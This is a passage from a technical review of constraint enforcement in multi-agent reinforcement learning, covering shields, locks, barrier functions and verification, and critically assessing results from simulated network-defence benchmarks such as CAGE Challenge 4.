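The package task gives the clearest evidence that it matters how penalties are divided among the robots. When all three robots receive the same penalty for a collision, they tend to get stuck, even though steering around the obstacle may require only one of them to change direction. Zheng and colleagues tried four versions with equal division, and the best reached the goal safely in 5.6% of episodes with one obstacle, compared with 35.6% for SafeDiSTL. The robots shared an actor in these versions, as they did in SafeDiSTL, so this comparison is fairer than the one with MAPPO-Lagrangian,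 whose robots had separate actors.

In navigation, SafeDiSTL's advantage came from reaching the goal more often, in 71.9% of episodes compared with 53.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. It kept the network connected slightly less often, in 54.7% compared with 56.6%. In the traffic task, equal division allowed more trips than SafeDiSTL with almost as little time above the limit. One possible reason is that all six agents affect the central area in much the same way, so dividing the cost unequally helps little.

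SafeDiSTL improves learning but does not provide a hard guarantee, because it limits the average worst violation. Its teams still broke the rule in 18% of package episodes with one obstacle and 45% of navigation episodes. The tasks also gave the agents much of the information they needed. The package robots observed each other's positions and speeds, and the traffic agents observed the queues in the central area. A defender that cannot observe its teammate's server would face a harder problem, even if the training algorithm divided the cost accurately.

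## Enforcing constraints outside the learned policy

A separate component can enforce a rule on a team trained with MADDPG or MAPPO. The policy still proposes an action at every step, and the component blocks or replaces any action that could break the rule. The engineer then has to verify the component and its model of the environment, which may have only a handful of states, instead of a network with thousands of parameters. If the proof holds for any policy, it remains valid after the policy is retrained.

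### A lock that only one defender can hold

An action mask is a list of the actions an agent may take at the current step. In MAPPO, the mask changes the actor's scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. If defender A gives waiting a score of 1 and restoring a score of 2, it restores with 73% probability. If the mask forbids restoring, the program replaces the 2 with minus infinity, so A waits with certainty. The same replacement works for MADDPG with discrete actions.

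For the two servers, A's mask has to depend on what B is doing, and a shared lock can supply this information. A small program that both defenders can reach records which of them holds the lock. A defender that wants to restore its server first requests the lock, and its mask permits "Restore" only if the request is granted. The program handles requests one at a time, so it grants only one of two simultaneous requests. The holder returns the lock when its server is back up.

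The defenders must request the lock before they act. If each mask only checked whether the other server was up at the start of the step, both masks would permit restoring, and the service could go down.

The lock needs no model of alerts or intruders, and it guarantees that two restorations never overlap. This keeps the service up only if nothing except a restoration can take a server offline. If A fails while holding the lock, B can never restore its server. A time limit fixes this but assumes that every restoration finishes within the limit. If the limit is ten steps and a restoration takes twelve, B can start while A's server is still offline.

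### Shields built from a rule and a model

Some actions are harmless now but make a later violation unavoidable, so checking only the present step is not enough. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct a shield that looks ahead. They start from a rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next" and "always" to ordinary logic. The rule for the two servers is

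$$\Box\,\neg(\text{off}_A \wedge \text{off}_B),$$

or "it is always true that A's and B's servers are not both offline".

The shield also needs a model that lists the possible states and which states can follow each joint action. The model can be coarse, because it only has to cover what affects the rule. For two agents in a corridor of six cells, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues keep only the distance between the agents and its direction, which gives 11 values instead of 36 pairs of positions.

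A program then treats the rule and the model as a game in which the team chooses actions and the environment chooses any outcome the model allows, however unlikely. Suppose that after "Restore" a server spends one step draining its connections, during which it is still up, then one step offline, and then returns. Each server is up, draining or offline, so there are nine joint states. The program works backwards:

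1. It removes the state in which both servers are offline, because this breaks the rule.
2. It removes every state from which the team cannot avoid a removed state. If both servers are draining, both will be offline at the next step whatever the defenders do, so this state goes too.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes. The seven states that remain are the winning region.

At each step, the shield receives the current state and the proposed joint action, and it allows the action if every possible next state is in the winning region. In this example, it blocks an action only when both defenders would start a restoration at the same step. Checking only whether the next state breaks the rule would miss this, because both servers are still up while they drain.

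When the shield blocks a joint action, it changes as few agents' actions as possible, so A might restore while B waits. During training, it also penalises each agent whose action it changed. The team can never leave the winning region, even while it is learning, provided that it starts inside the region, the model includes everything that can really happen, and the shield receives the true state.

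ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shielding on four grid maps with two agents and CQ-learning, an algorithm in which agents consider each other only where they might conflict. The trained teams averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions without a shield, depending on the map, and none with one. The shield also raised the reward on three maps, in one case from 30.38 to 73.94, and lowered it slightly on the fourth. One explanation they offer for the higher rewards is that unsafe actions can destabilise learning.

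The obvious alternative is a larger collision penalty. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns alone, no penalty tested guaranteed zero collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets.

The drawback of a single shield for the whole team is its size. With three states per server, two servers have 9 joint states and ten have 59,049. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not construct such a shield for more than two agents on these maps.

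### Factored shields and MADDPG's collisions

Factored shielding divides the space into regions and gives each region a small shield that checks only the agents in that region. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow the move. Otherwise, it takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is. Each shield must therefore account for agents that try to leave its region but are blocked.

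Someone has to choose the regions by hand, and the choice has to suit the rule. Collisions are local, so grid blocks work well. In network defence, the natural regions are zones, but if the two redundant servers are in different zones, neither zone's shield can enforce the rule alone.

Factored shields allowed ElSayed-Aly and colleagues to test MADDPG on two tasks in which four agents cross an open space to reach their targets. The table gives the total collisions over 20,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

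| Task | MADDPG | MADDPG with factored shield | Effect of the shield on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 207 | 0 | Similar reward |
| Antipodal | 14,419 | 0 | Lower reward |

The unshielded teams collided about once every 97 episodes in the first task and 0.7 times per episode in the second. These rates include early exploration, so they don't show how often the finished policies would collide. In the second task, unshielded MADDPG earned more than the shielded version despite losing a point for each collision, so the reward favoured breaking the rule.

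Dividing the shield also reduced the agents' reward on all four grid maps. On one map, they earned 37.96 with factored shields and 73.94 with a centralised one. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that this is because agents lose time when they switch between shields.

### Shields for agents that act separately

These shields check the agents' proposed actions together before any agent acts, which requires communication at every step. Without communication, each agent needs its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of actions from those lists must be safe.

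Adalat and colleagues let local shields permit more actions by using contracts, which commit each agent in advance to an obligation written in temporal logic. In one of their tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back. Because either holder might walk away, an ordinary local shield keeps the runner out. Under the contract, the holders must stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can cross.

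Before training, a program certifies each contract. It first checks that the obligations together imply the team's rule. It then works backwards, as in the shield game, to check that every agent always has at least one permitted action and that no combination of permitted actions leads out of the safe region. The program certifies all the obligations at once, so two agents can rely on each other without circular reasoning. During training, a selection algorithm tries different certified contracts and favours those with higher reward. Every certified contract is safe, so the algorithm can switch to any of them, but only between episodes.

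Adalat and colleagues tested six tasks, three of which had no ordinary factored shield for the chosen rules. Where ordinary factored shields could work, agents using contracts earned more reward and approached the performance of a shielded central controller. The proof requires a finite model that is exact for the rule, and each agent must be able to work out its permitted actions from what it observes. The defenders could use a contract under which B never restores during an episode, but an intruder on B's server would then stay there. A contract based on a shared clock could give each defender a turn to restore.

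Yang and Yoshida handle limited observations by having each local shield track every situation consistent with what its agent has observed. The shield permits only actions that are safe in all of these situations. Sometimes no such action exists, which they call shield failure.

Three agents moved at random on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, and a run succeeded if all three reached their targets. When the agents could observe one cell around them, the shield failed in 41.4% of runs and 25.6% succeeded. When they could observe two cells around them, it failed in 2.2% and 53.3% succeeded. Without a shield, 3.1% of runs succeeded and the rest ended in a collision. A more cautious shield never failed, but fewer than 1% of its runs succeeded because it mostly kept the agents where they were. No run with either shield ended in a collision. An engineer would still have to decide what a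 network defender should do when its shield has no safe action available.

### Simulating a way back

MAMPS (multi-agent model predictive shielding), by Zhang and colleagues, checks each step while the team is running instead of preparing for every state in advance. It needs an accurate simulator and a backup policy that can bring the team to a state where it can safely stay indefinitely. For robots, the backup policy brakes as hard as possible to bring them to rest, where they can remain.

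At each step, MAMPS simulates the actions proposed by the learned policies. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to 120 steps to check whether every robot stops without a collision. If so, the robots take the proposed actions. Otherwise, MAMPS switches the robots that would fail the check to the backup policy and repeats the check, because a robot that suddenly brakes may be in another robot's way. If the switching stops without finding a safe combination, every robot uses the backup policy.

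Braking distance determines how conservative MAMPS is. Under Zhang and colleagues' acceleration limits, a robot moving at speed 1 needs 40 steps and half a unit of distance to stop. At the top speed of 3, it needs 120 steps and 4.5 units, more than twice the width of the arena, so MAMPS would never allow that speed.

The safety proof assumes that the team starts in a state from which the backup policy can rescue it. MAMPS allows a combination of actions only if the backup policy could also rescue the team from the next state. If no other combination passes this test, MAMPS uses the backup policy, which keeps the team in such a state, so the team can always recover. The proof also assumes that the simulator predicts the next state exactly, with no randomness, and that MAMPS observes the full state and controls every robot.

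Zhang and colleagues trained the policies with MADDPG and a collision penalty. With four robots and four obstacles, a robot got through an episode without a collision less than 50% of the time. With MAMPS, every robot was safe in all 500 test episodes.

Robots reached fewer goals with MAMPS than with unshielded MADDPG. The gap was small with three robots but large with four, probably because the robots got in each other's way more often and had to brake. The comparison somewhat favors unshielded MADDPG, since a robot that collided on the way to its goal still counted as having reached it. MAMPS did much better than a simpler shield that made every robot brake whenever one was in danger, often by a factor of ten.

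MAMPS can leave a team stuck, as with the two defenders. If both propose restoring, the simulation predicts an outage for which both are responsible, so MAMPS switches both to waiting. If their policies are deterministic and the alerts don't change, they propose the same thing at the next step, and neither server ever gets restored. A rule that always gives A priority would solve this.

### Barrier functions and corrected actions

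A control barrier function replaces the simulation with a formula that measures how close a system is to the edge of a safe region. Limiting how fast this measure can change keeps the system inside. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Cai, Cao et al., 2021) adds such functions to MADDPG to avoid collisions.

Their safe region comes from braking distance. If a robot is at distance $d$ from an obstacle, must stay at least $d_s$ away and can brake at a rate of at most $a$, its approach speed $w$ must satisfy

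$$w \le \sqrt{2a(d-d_s)}.$$

With a braking rate of $a=1$ and half a unit of spare distance, the limit on closing speed is 1. For two robots approaching each other, Cai and colleagues add the braking rates together, which raises the limit to 1.41. Each robot then relies on the other to brake. If they are closing at 1.41 and one doesn't brake, the other needs a full unit of distance to avoid a collision but has only half.

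The barrier condition turns this speed limit into a limit on the robot's acceleration $u$. A correction layer then finds the permitted acceleration closest to the one MADDPG proposed, $\hat{u}$:

$$\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u-\hat{u}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^{\top}u \le b.$$

The values of $g$ and $b$ depend on the positions and speeds of the robot and its neighbours. In one dimension, if MADDPG proposes accelerating towards an obstacle at 0.8 and the limit is −0.2, the layer outputs −0.2, which is gentle braking. If the limit were 1, the layer would leave the proposal unchanged.

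Sometimes no safe correction exists. A robot between two others may have to accelerate to the right to avoid one and to the left to avoid the other. A robot that notices an obstacle too late may need to brake at 1.3 when its brakes provide only 1. Cai and colleagues give no rule for such cases. An engineer could use a fixed fallback, such as full braking, or allow the limit to give way at a price:

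$$\min_{u,\;s\ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u-\hat{u}\rVert^2 + \rho s \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^{\top}u \le b+s.$$

If $\rho$ is large enough, the slack $s$ is zero whenever a safe correction exists. When none exists, the layer still outputs an action, but the guarantee no longer holds.

In Cai and colleagues' experiment, two robots patrolled an area with three obstacles. Over 25,000 training episodes, MADDPG had 12,634 collisions and MADDPG with barrier functions had none. The team with barrier functions also earned high reward from the beginning, but this is weak evidence of how well it learned to patrol, because most of the reward was for keeping a safe distance, which the barrier functions maintained by correcting the robots' actions.

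The algorithm stores the corrected action in the replay buffer, so the critic learns from the actions the robots actually took. It therefore has few or no examples of what happens after an unsafe action, and the actor may keep proposing such actions. As a result, the trained policy may be unsafe without the correction layer.

### Learning the barrier together with the policy

Barrier functions are hard to write by hand for robots that see only nearby neighbours and whose dynamics are not known exactly. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) train a barrier function as part of DGPPO, an algorithm based on MAPPO. They also argue that correction layers can lead to deadlock because they make the smallest change to the current action without considering what follows.

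DGPPO's barrier $B$ is the worst violation that will occur from the present state onwards if the team keeps following its current policy. A negative value is a safety margin. If the smallest distance still to come is one metre more than the rule requires, $B$ is −1. With the setting used in the experiments, each step must satisfy

$$B(\text{next}) \le 0.7\,B(\text{now}),$$

so a team with a margin of 1 may use up at most 0.3 of it in one step.

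DGPPO learns $B$ from runs without random exploration and uses it to modify MAPPO's update. If an action satisfies the condition, the update uses the action's ordinary advantage; otherwise, it ignores the reward and makes the action less likely, in proportion to the size of the violation. DGPPO therefore needs no model of the dynamics, but it collects twice as much data as MAPPO.

In seven simulated tasks with three agents, DGPPO kept nearly 100% of agents safe for the whole episode and performed about as well as methods that ignored safety. It used the same settings for every task, whereas fixed penalties and MAPPO-Lagrangian needed different ones. In one task, replacing the learned barrier with a handwritten one reduced the safety rate by about 15%. Zhang, So and colleagues also report that the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code updates its multipliers with a step size of only $10^{-7}$, and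 that a step size of 0.1 made training unstable.

These results are good, but they don't guarantee safety. Each trained policy was tested from 32 starting positions, and even 96 episodes without a violation would leave a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the probability of a violation per episode. The theorem guarantees safety only if the barrier condition holds in every state, which Zhang, So and colleagues admit is hard to achieve with learning. It also assumes deterministic dynamics. Nothing checks the actions at run time, so DGPPO is closer to constrained training than to a shield.

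### Making unsafe actions less likely

A shield that rejects every action with any risk may leave an agent with nothing useful to do. A probabilistic logic shield instead makes risky actions less likely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) introduced the idea for single agents, and *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) extended it to teams.

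The designer writes logical rules that give the probability that each action is safe. The shield then changes the policy $\pi$ to

$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{safe} \mid s)}\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

where the denominator is the average safety of the original policy. Suppose defender A restores with a probability of 0.6, and restoring is safe 20% of the time while waiting is always safe. The original policy is then safe 52% of the time. The shield reduces the probability of restoring to 23%, which raises the safety to about 82%.

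Chatterji and Acar prove that each agent's shielded policy is at least as safe as its original policy, as measured by that agent's own shield. They state that this is an improvement in expectation and does not guarantee safety at every step. The shield does remove any action whose safety probability is exactly zero, so the designer can still forbid an action outright.

Shielding is harder in teams because the safety of restoring A's server depends on what B does, and B's shield is changing B's behaviour too. The theorem compares each agent only with its own shield's estimates, so it does not bound the probability of an outage that A and B cause together. Chatterji and Acar tested shields with independent Q-learning and PPO in small games such as stag hunt, where they reduced violations and improved cooperation. Since the method works with a PPO actor, it should be compatible with MAPPO, but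 these tests do not show how well it would work with a central critic.

### Verifying a policy before deployment

An engineer can try to prove beforehand that the trained policy never breaks the rule, instead of checking actions while the team runs. A program searches for a counterexample, meaning a reachable state in which the policy's action leads to a violation. If the search covers every possibility and finds none, the team needs no shield or extra communication. If it finds one, the engineer can use it to see what to fix.

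Decision trees suit this method because each endpoint covers a simple region of observations and has one action. Five trees with 16 endpoints each have only about a million combinations of endpoints to check. A neural network with ReLU units is a linear function within each pattern of on and off units, but the 128 hidden units in the illustrative CAGE actor allow up to $3.4\times10^{38}$ patterns. Many cannot occur, and a good program can exclude large groups of them at once, but it is not guaranteed to finish.

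To prove that a rule holds throughout a run, the program also has to check every environment state that the team's actions could lead to. A network of 48 hosts, each with three possible states, has about $8\times10^{22}$ joint states, not counting the agents' memories. Zhang and colleagues argue that verification quickly becomes intractable when the state has to include obstacles and other agents. This is why MAMPS checks only the state that is about to occur.

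A shield avoids much of this growth because it works without predicting the policy's actions. The shield for the two servers has nine states, regardless of how many alerts the defenders observe. A verifier must include those alerts because they determine the policy's actions, unless it treats every action as possible.

Yang and Yoshida use that assumption to verify a shield instead of a policy. They give the shielded model to PRISM, a program that calculates the highest probability of a violation over all possible policies. If that probability is zero, any policy is safe with the shield in place, including one that MADDPG or MAPPO has not trained yet.

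### The guarantees compared

The table compares the methods. Its last column describes different experiments, so the entries do not rank the methods against each other.

| Method | Kind of guarantee | Model needed | Communication at run time | Cost in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared lock | Hard: restorations never overlap | None | Both defenders with the lock | Waiting for the lock |
| Centralised shield | Hard, during and after training | Coarse model of everything that affects the rule | All states and proposed actions | Reward rose on three of four maps |
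| Factored shield | Hard, during and after training | Coarse model for each region | Agents with nearby shields | None in one MADDPG task, some in another |
| Contracts | Hard, during and after training | Finite model, exact for the rule | None, if agents can work out their own permitted actions | Small where ordinary factored shields also worked |
| Local shields that track possible states | Hard until no safe action remains | Possible transitions and observations | None | None for the less cautious shield, compared with unshielded random moves |
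| MAMPS | Hard | Exact simulator and a backup policy | Full state and central control | Small with three robots, large with four |
| Barrier functions with correction | Hard while a correction exists | Robots' dynamics and braking limits | Neighbours' positions, speeds and accelerations | Unclear from the patrol task |
| DGPPO | Hard only if the learned condition holds in every state; otherwise a measured rate | None, but training needs a simulator | None beyond local sensing | Small |
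| Probabilistic logic shield | Safer than the original policy on average | Probability that each action is safe | None required | Varies with the game |
| Verification before deployment | Hard, if the proof succeeds | Full model of environment and policy | None | None from the proof, but small policies may earn less |

### When the assumptions fail

A model can be wrong because it leaves out something that can happen. Suppose an intruder can crash one server at any step, taking it offline for the next step. The earlier shield still lets A start a restoration, and the intruder can crash B's server just as A's goes offline. If the engineer adds the crash to the model and repeats the backward calculation, only three of the nine states remain in the winning region, and in all three the only permitted action is for both defenders to wait. The engineer can accept a guarantee that doesn't cover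 this attack, accept a shield that never permits a restoration, or replace the hard constraint with a limit on the probability of an outage.

Even with a perfect model, the shield can approve an unsafe action if it receives the wrong state. If an intruder makes B's server appear up when it is down, the shield will approve A's restoration, and its proof will still be valid for the state it received. The shield's information should therefore come from a source that is harder to falsify than the alerts the policy uses, such as a direct test of whether the server answers requests.

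Finally, a shield enforces only written rules, so two defenders that never restore anything still obey the rule about the servers. The temporal logic that Adalat and colleagues use can forbid an event, but it cannot require something to happen eventually, such as the removal of every intruder. It can express a deadline, such as removal within 50 steps, but a shield can enforce this only if the team can always meet it. Other missing rules are harder to notice. For example, if both servers depend on the same database and a defender restores it, users lose the service even though both servers stay up and every action passes the check.

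## Evidence from simulated network defence

Both limitations matter in network defence because the strongest responses to an intrusion, such as reinstalling a server, also interrupt people's work. The intruder can watch how the defence reacts and change tactics, so a constraint violation that was rare in testing may become common. Staff in the security operations centre, who monitor the organisation's network, also have to explain the defence's actions. If a hospital's records go offline for ten minutes, they will have to say what evidence justified this and whether a milder action would have been enough.

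### How CAGE Challenge 4 works

Most of the evidence on MAPPO and MADDPG in this field comes from CAGE Challenge 4, which runs in the CybORG simulator. Five agents defend two deployed networks, each with a restricted and an operational zone, and a headquarters with three zones. The intruder starts in a contractor's network. The simulator randomly gives each zone one to six servers and three to ten user machines (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*).

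The standard intruder follows a script. It looks for machines, scans their services, breaks in as an ordinary user, gains administrator rights and disrupts services. A fixed table of probabilities determines its next move. The defenders can do nothing ("Sleep") or choose from these main actions:

| Action | Steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 | Watches for suspicious activity |
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Closes or reopens a path between zones, which users may need too |
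| Analyse | 2 | Gathers information about one machine |
| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a fake service that exposes an intruder who attacks it |
| Remove | 3 | Removes an intruder that has only ordinary user access |
| Restore | 5 | Resets the machine, which removes any intruder but interrupts its work |

Simulated users sometimes trigger false alarms. The team loses points when these users cannot work, and loses the most when the failure affects the operational zone that the current mission phase depends on. A perfect score is zero.

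According to Silva, Kiely and colleagues (2025), the best heuristic entry, a defender that follows hand-written rules, had a default score of −113, while the best entry trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning scored −193. The successful heuristics chose only valid actions, filtered the alerts, adjusted network traffic to the mission phase and restored machines selectively. People wrote these rules and can in principle read them, so on this benchmark a designer did not have to accept an unreadable policy to get the best published defence. The scores do not show whether either defender kept to any limit on interruptions.

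### PPO methods compared with MADDPG and QMIX

In a study presented at a workshop in October 2025 and published in its proceedings in January 2026, Rigoni and colleagues trained several algorithms on the challenge, with five runs for each. The PPO methods consistently outperformed MADDPG and QMIX. Independent PPO did slightly better than MAPPO, although both reached similar scores by the end of training. None of the algorithms matched the top challenge entries.

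The researchers suggest that PPO explores better because its policies are stochastic, and that the large replay buffers of MADDPG and QMIX contain outdated experience. This is plausible, but the comparison also favoured PPO. They tuned only the discount factor and the learning rate, using independent PPO. A separate search for each algorithm would have been slow, since a single training run took about 30 hours on a laptop processor. MADDPG's biased gradient estimator for discrete actions may also have hurt its results. The study is a good reason to try PPO first on this benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about what a carefully tuned MADDPG team could achieve.

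A more serious problem was that the defenders' actions had no consistent link to the intruder's activity. Rigoni and colleagues found that the patterns of behaviour changed little when they altered the rewards or the environment. They also excluded the Sleep action to make the patterns clearer, so the analysis does not show how often the agents would have chosen to do nothing. An analyst who had to justify a restoration by one of these teams could not assume that the team had responded to an intruder.

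### Giving the defenders operating budgets

Silva's preprint of June 2026 tests whether a team can defend the network within limits that security staff might set. The whole team shares three budgets for each 500-step episode.

| Budget | Limit | What uses it up |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | 50 | Each choice of Restore |
| False-positive responses | 10 | Each choice of Restore by an agent that sees no alert |
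| Firewall changes | 20 | Each choice to block or allow traffic |

An episode is acceptable only if the team stays within all three limits. Silva chose them as stress-test thresholds and expects an organisation to replace them with its own, based on its service agreements, rules for firewall changes and number of analysts.

The counts are rough proxies for harm. Restoring a rarely used laptop uses as much of the downtime budget as restoring a server everyone depends on. The false-positive count rises when a defender correctly restores a machine whose intruder has raised no alert, but not when it restores a machine on which a user's harmless activity has raised one.

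The downtime count probably also overstates the number of restorations. A policy that chose valid actions at random had an average count of 426.1. It should choose Analyse, Deploy Decoy and Remove about as often as Restore, and doing all four once takes 12 steps. Completing each action 426 times would therefore take 5,112 steps, but the five agents have only 2,500 between them in an episode. The count therefore seems to include choices of Restore made while an earlier action was still running.

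Silva's main comparison includes three versions of MAPPO. MAPPO-GAT maximises only reward and uses a graph attention network, which represents machines and zones as linked points and combines information along the links. C-MAPPO-GAT adds a Lagrange multiplier for each budget and a fallback rule that blocks further use of a budget once it has run out. ACD³-GAT also takes the remaining budgets as an input and adds, among other components, a memory meant to track the opponent and a shield that estimates how an intrusion might spread.

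The table shows the main results. The worst-tenth column gives the average return of the worst 10% of episodes.

| Defender | Episodes | Average return | Worst tenth | Average downtime count | Episodes over the downtime budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 | 0% |
| Random valid actions | 140 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 426.1 | 100% |
| Simple alert rules | 140 | −8,124 | −10,456 | 115.9 | 100% |
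| Independent PPO | 600 | −4,254 | −6,299 | 314.4 | 100% |
| MAPPO, ordinary network | 200 | −3,937 | −6,226 | 316.2 | 100% |
| MAPPO-GAT | 600 | −3,979 | −5,864 | 355.4 | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| ACD³-GAT | 600 | −8,144 | −11,074 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

Each method with 600 episodes had three runs of 200 episodes. The ordinary MAPPO network had only one run, so its small lead over MAPPO-GAT in average return is weak evidence that it performs better.

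MAPPO-GAT exceeded the downtime budget in every episode, as did random actions, while C-MAPPO-GAT exceeded it in only two of 600. However, the budgets appear in neither MAPPO-GAT's reward nor its observations, so its training gave it no incentive to conserve restorations. The result confirms that the challenge's reward alone does not impose this limit, but not that MAPPO would disregard a limit included in its training.

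The comparison would have been more informative with two simple baselines, MAPPO with a fixed penalty for each restoration and reward-only MAPPO with the same fallback rule. Without the second, it is unclear how much of C-MAPPO-GAT's improvement came from learning and how much from the rule. Silva lists versions with only the multipliers or only the rule as future work. The average of 15.5 is far below the budget, so the downtime rule alone is unlikely to explain it. The false-positive rule may have helped, because it allows ten restorations without a visible alert and blocks any more.

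### Why doing nothing is the harder comparison

C-MAPPO-GAT's average return was 200 points below that of a team that did nothing, and the idle team's worst episodes were less bad. A team that does nothing also satisfies all three budgets in every episode, since it never restores a machine or changes a firewall. The difference in return may be due to chance because there were only three training runs, but the experiment provides no evidence that C-MAPPO-GAT defended the network better than an idle team.

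Silva argues that the loss of reward is necessary because a policy that breaks its budgets cannot be deployed. This is a good argument against MAPPO-GAT under the stated limits, but it does not justify deploying C-MAPPO-GAT, because a useful constrained defender must both satisfy the budgets and do better than leaving the network alone.

The rate of catastrophic episodes also does not show that C-MAPPO-GAT protects the network. An episode is catastrophic if its average alert level exceeds 8. C-MAPPO-GAT had no such episodes, but neither did the idle team, which let the intruder proceed unopposed. With random actions, 10.7% of episodes were catastrophic, even though the return was higher than for doing nothing. A low alert level is therefore weak evidence that the network is safe.

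The returns also suggest that all these teams were poor defenders. Even the best return, −3,937, is a loss about 20 times that of the best learned challenge entry. The ratio is inexact because Silva used a different training and evaluation setup and treats the published scores only as reference points. Keeping within budget lowered the return by about 3,000 points, but this difference is between two weak policies, so it gives little indication of how much a strong policy would lose under the same budget. The best heuristic might already have kept within the budget, but its published results do not include the individual actions needed to check.

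Training was short, and the 600 "evaluated" episodes appear to be the three training runs. If so, the averages include early versions of each policy and may understate how well the final versions perform. Longer training did not change the overall result. In two runs of 300 episodes each, C-MAPPO-GAT had an average return of −6,962, an average downtime count of 10.1 and violations in 0.7% of episodes. ACD³-GAT had an average return of −8,132 and broke the downtime budget in 14.3% of episodes.

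Silva measured these violation rates and claims no formal guarantee for them. C-MAPPO-GAT had two violations in 600 episodes. If those episodes were independent tests of one finished policy, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be about 1%. But the episodes came from three separate runs, and probably from policies that were still changing, so the bound does not strictly apply to the policy an engineer would install.

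### How violations get past the fallback

The rule still allows violations because it blocks restorations only once the budget is gone, and all five defenders check the same balance before any of them acts. Suppose the team has used 49 of its 50 restorations. Each defender correctly sees that one is left, so the rule lets all five choose Restore, and the total rises to 54.

If the rule works as described, no episode can exceed 54 restorations, which also changes how to interpret ACD³-GAT's results. Its average of 48.2 is below the budget, but 13.8% of its episodes exceeded the budget, as can happen when only the average is limited. Given the ceiling and the violation rate, the average could be this high only if at least three-quarters of the episodes used more than 40 restorations. ACD³-GAT therefore seems to have learned little restraint, using most of its budget in most episodes and relying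 on the rule to keep its violations small.

A shared counter that worked like the lock on the two servers would prevent the overshoot. Each defender would have to reserve a restoration before choosing it, which would make the downtime budget a hard constraint.

*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2021) describes a more general option, which puts a constraint solver inside the agent's decision loop. The engineer writes the requirements as logical formulas, and the solver checks whether a proposed action satisfies them. Let $x_i$ be 1 if defender $i$ wants to restore and 0 otherwise. After 49 restorations, the formula would be

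$$49 + x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 \le 50,$$

so the solver would reject any joint action with more than one restoration. It would have to receive all five proposals together. Five solvers that each checked one defender's proposal would repeat the original mistake.

Silva's results tables give violation rates only for downtime, so they do not show how often the main methods satisfied all three budgets. A smaller test covered all three. It used a recurrent network to predict whether the team would exceed a budget within the next 100 steps, and used those predictions to screen the actions of a trained ACD³-GAT policy. Over 100 episodes, the team exceeded the downtime budget in 5%, the false-positive budget in 8% and the firewall budget in 31%.

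The average of 105.2 firewall changes per episode is hard to reconcile with the method. The screen is supposed to reject any action that would exceed a budget, which should limit firewall changes to slightly more than 20. If the 69% of episodes within the budget made at most 20 changes each, the rest must have averaged at least 295. Either the screen did not work as described or the count included changes that it did not control. An engineer would need to resolve this before relying on the rule for any budget.

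Some of ACD³-GAT's other components also need checking. One is meant to emphasise the worst episode in each batch of eight, but the formula as written subtracts a tenth of that episode's reward advantage, which gives it less weight. Another is meant to call on a human when the probability of the policy's most probable action is below a threshold. The default threshold is zero, so the check can never trigger at that setting. A 30-episode test of this component therefore provides no evidence about human oversight.

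### New networks and an attacker that learns

Silva also tested some of the trained teams on network layouts they had not seen during training. Over 120 episodes, C-MAPPO-GAT never exceeded the downtime budget and averaged a count of 14.9, while MAPPO-GAT exceeded it every time and averaged 345.7. The fallback does not depend on the layout, so C-MAPPO-GAT's compliance is less surprising than if the limit were purely learned. C-MAPPO-GAT had a lower return, at −7,286 compared with −3,517 for MAPPO-GAT.

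A harder test replaced the scripted intruder with a learning attacker. For each method, the attacker used PPO to adapt to one frozen team of defenders over 20 updates. At the worst point, MAPPO-GAT's return had fallen by 1,147 points, compared with 476 for C-MAPPO-GAT and 541 for ACD³-GAT. Silva interprets the smaller declines as a sign that constraints make a defence more robust.

Another explanation is that a weak defence's return has less room to fall. If MAPPO-GAT started near its usual average, its worst return would still have been about −5,100, well above C-MAPPO-GAT's normal level. ACD³-GAT ended the test 680 points better than it began, which suggests that 20 updates did not produce a consistently dangerous attacker. With only one trained team per method, the test also cannot separate the method's effect from chance variation in training.

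An intruder could also exploit the budget. An attacker who knows that the defenders can't restore machines after 50 attempts could set off alerts on unimportant machines until the budget is gone, then attack the servers, all while the team stays within its limit. To prevent this, an engineer could reserve part of the budget for critical servers or have a person authorise more restorations when it runs low. Silva recommends involving people when a budget runs out, but in the experiments the fallback only blocks the actions that count against the budget.

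### Tracing what the defenders did

A budget shows how often defenders restored machines, but not whether the restorations were necessary. Claypoole and colleagues developed a way to check this for CAGE Challenge 2, an earlier and simpler competition in which one agent defends the whole network. They examined the entries from the teams Cardiffuni and Mindrake, which came first and third.

The method records the true state of each of 12 machines before and after every step, without looking inside the neural networks. A machine is either unknown to the intruder, discovered, accessible to the intruder through an ordinary user account, or under the intruder's full control. If the defender and the intruder act on different machines in the same step, the analysts can tell which action caused which change. They can then count how often each kind of action had any effect.

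The analysis covered 9,000 episodes. Excluding episodes in which the intruder did nothing, about 56% of Cardiffuni's actions were attempts to remove an intruder. Only 0.26% of its actions were removals on a machine where the intruder had the user-level access that Remove can eliminate, so fewer than one removal in 200 could have worked. The agent still won the competition, so a high score does not prove that a defender's individual actions make sense.

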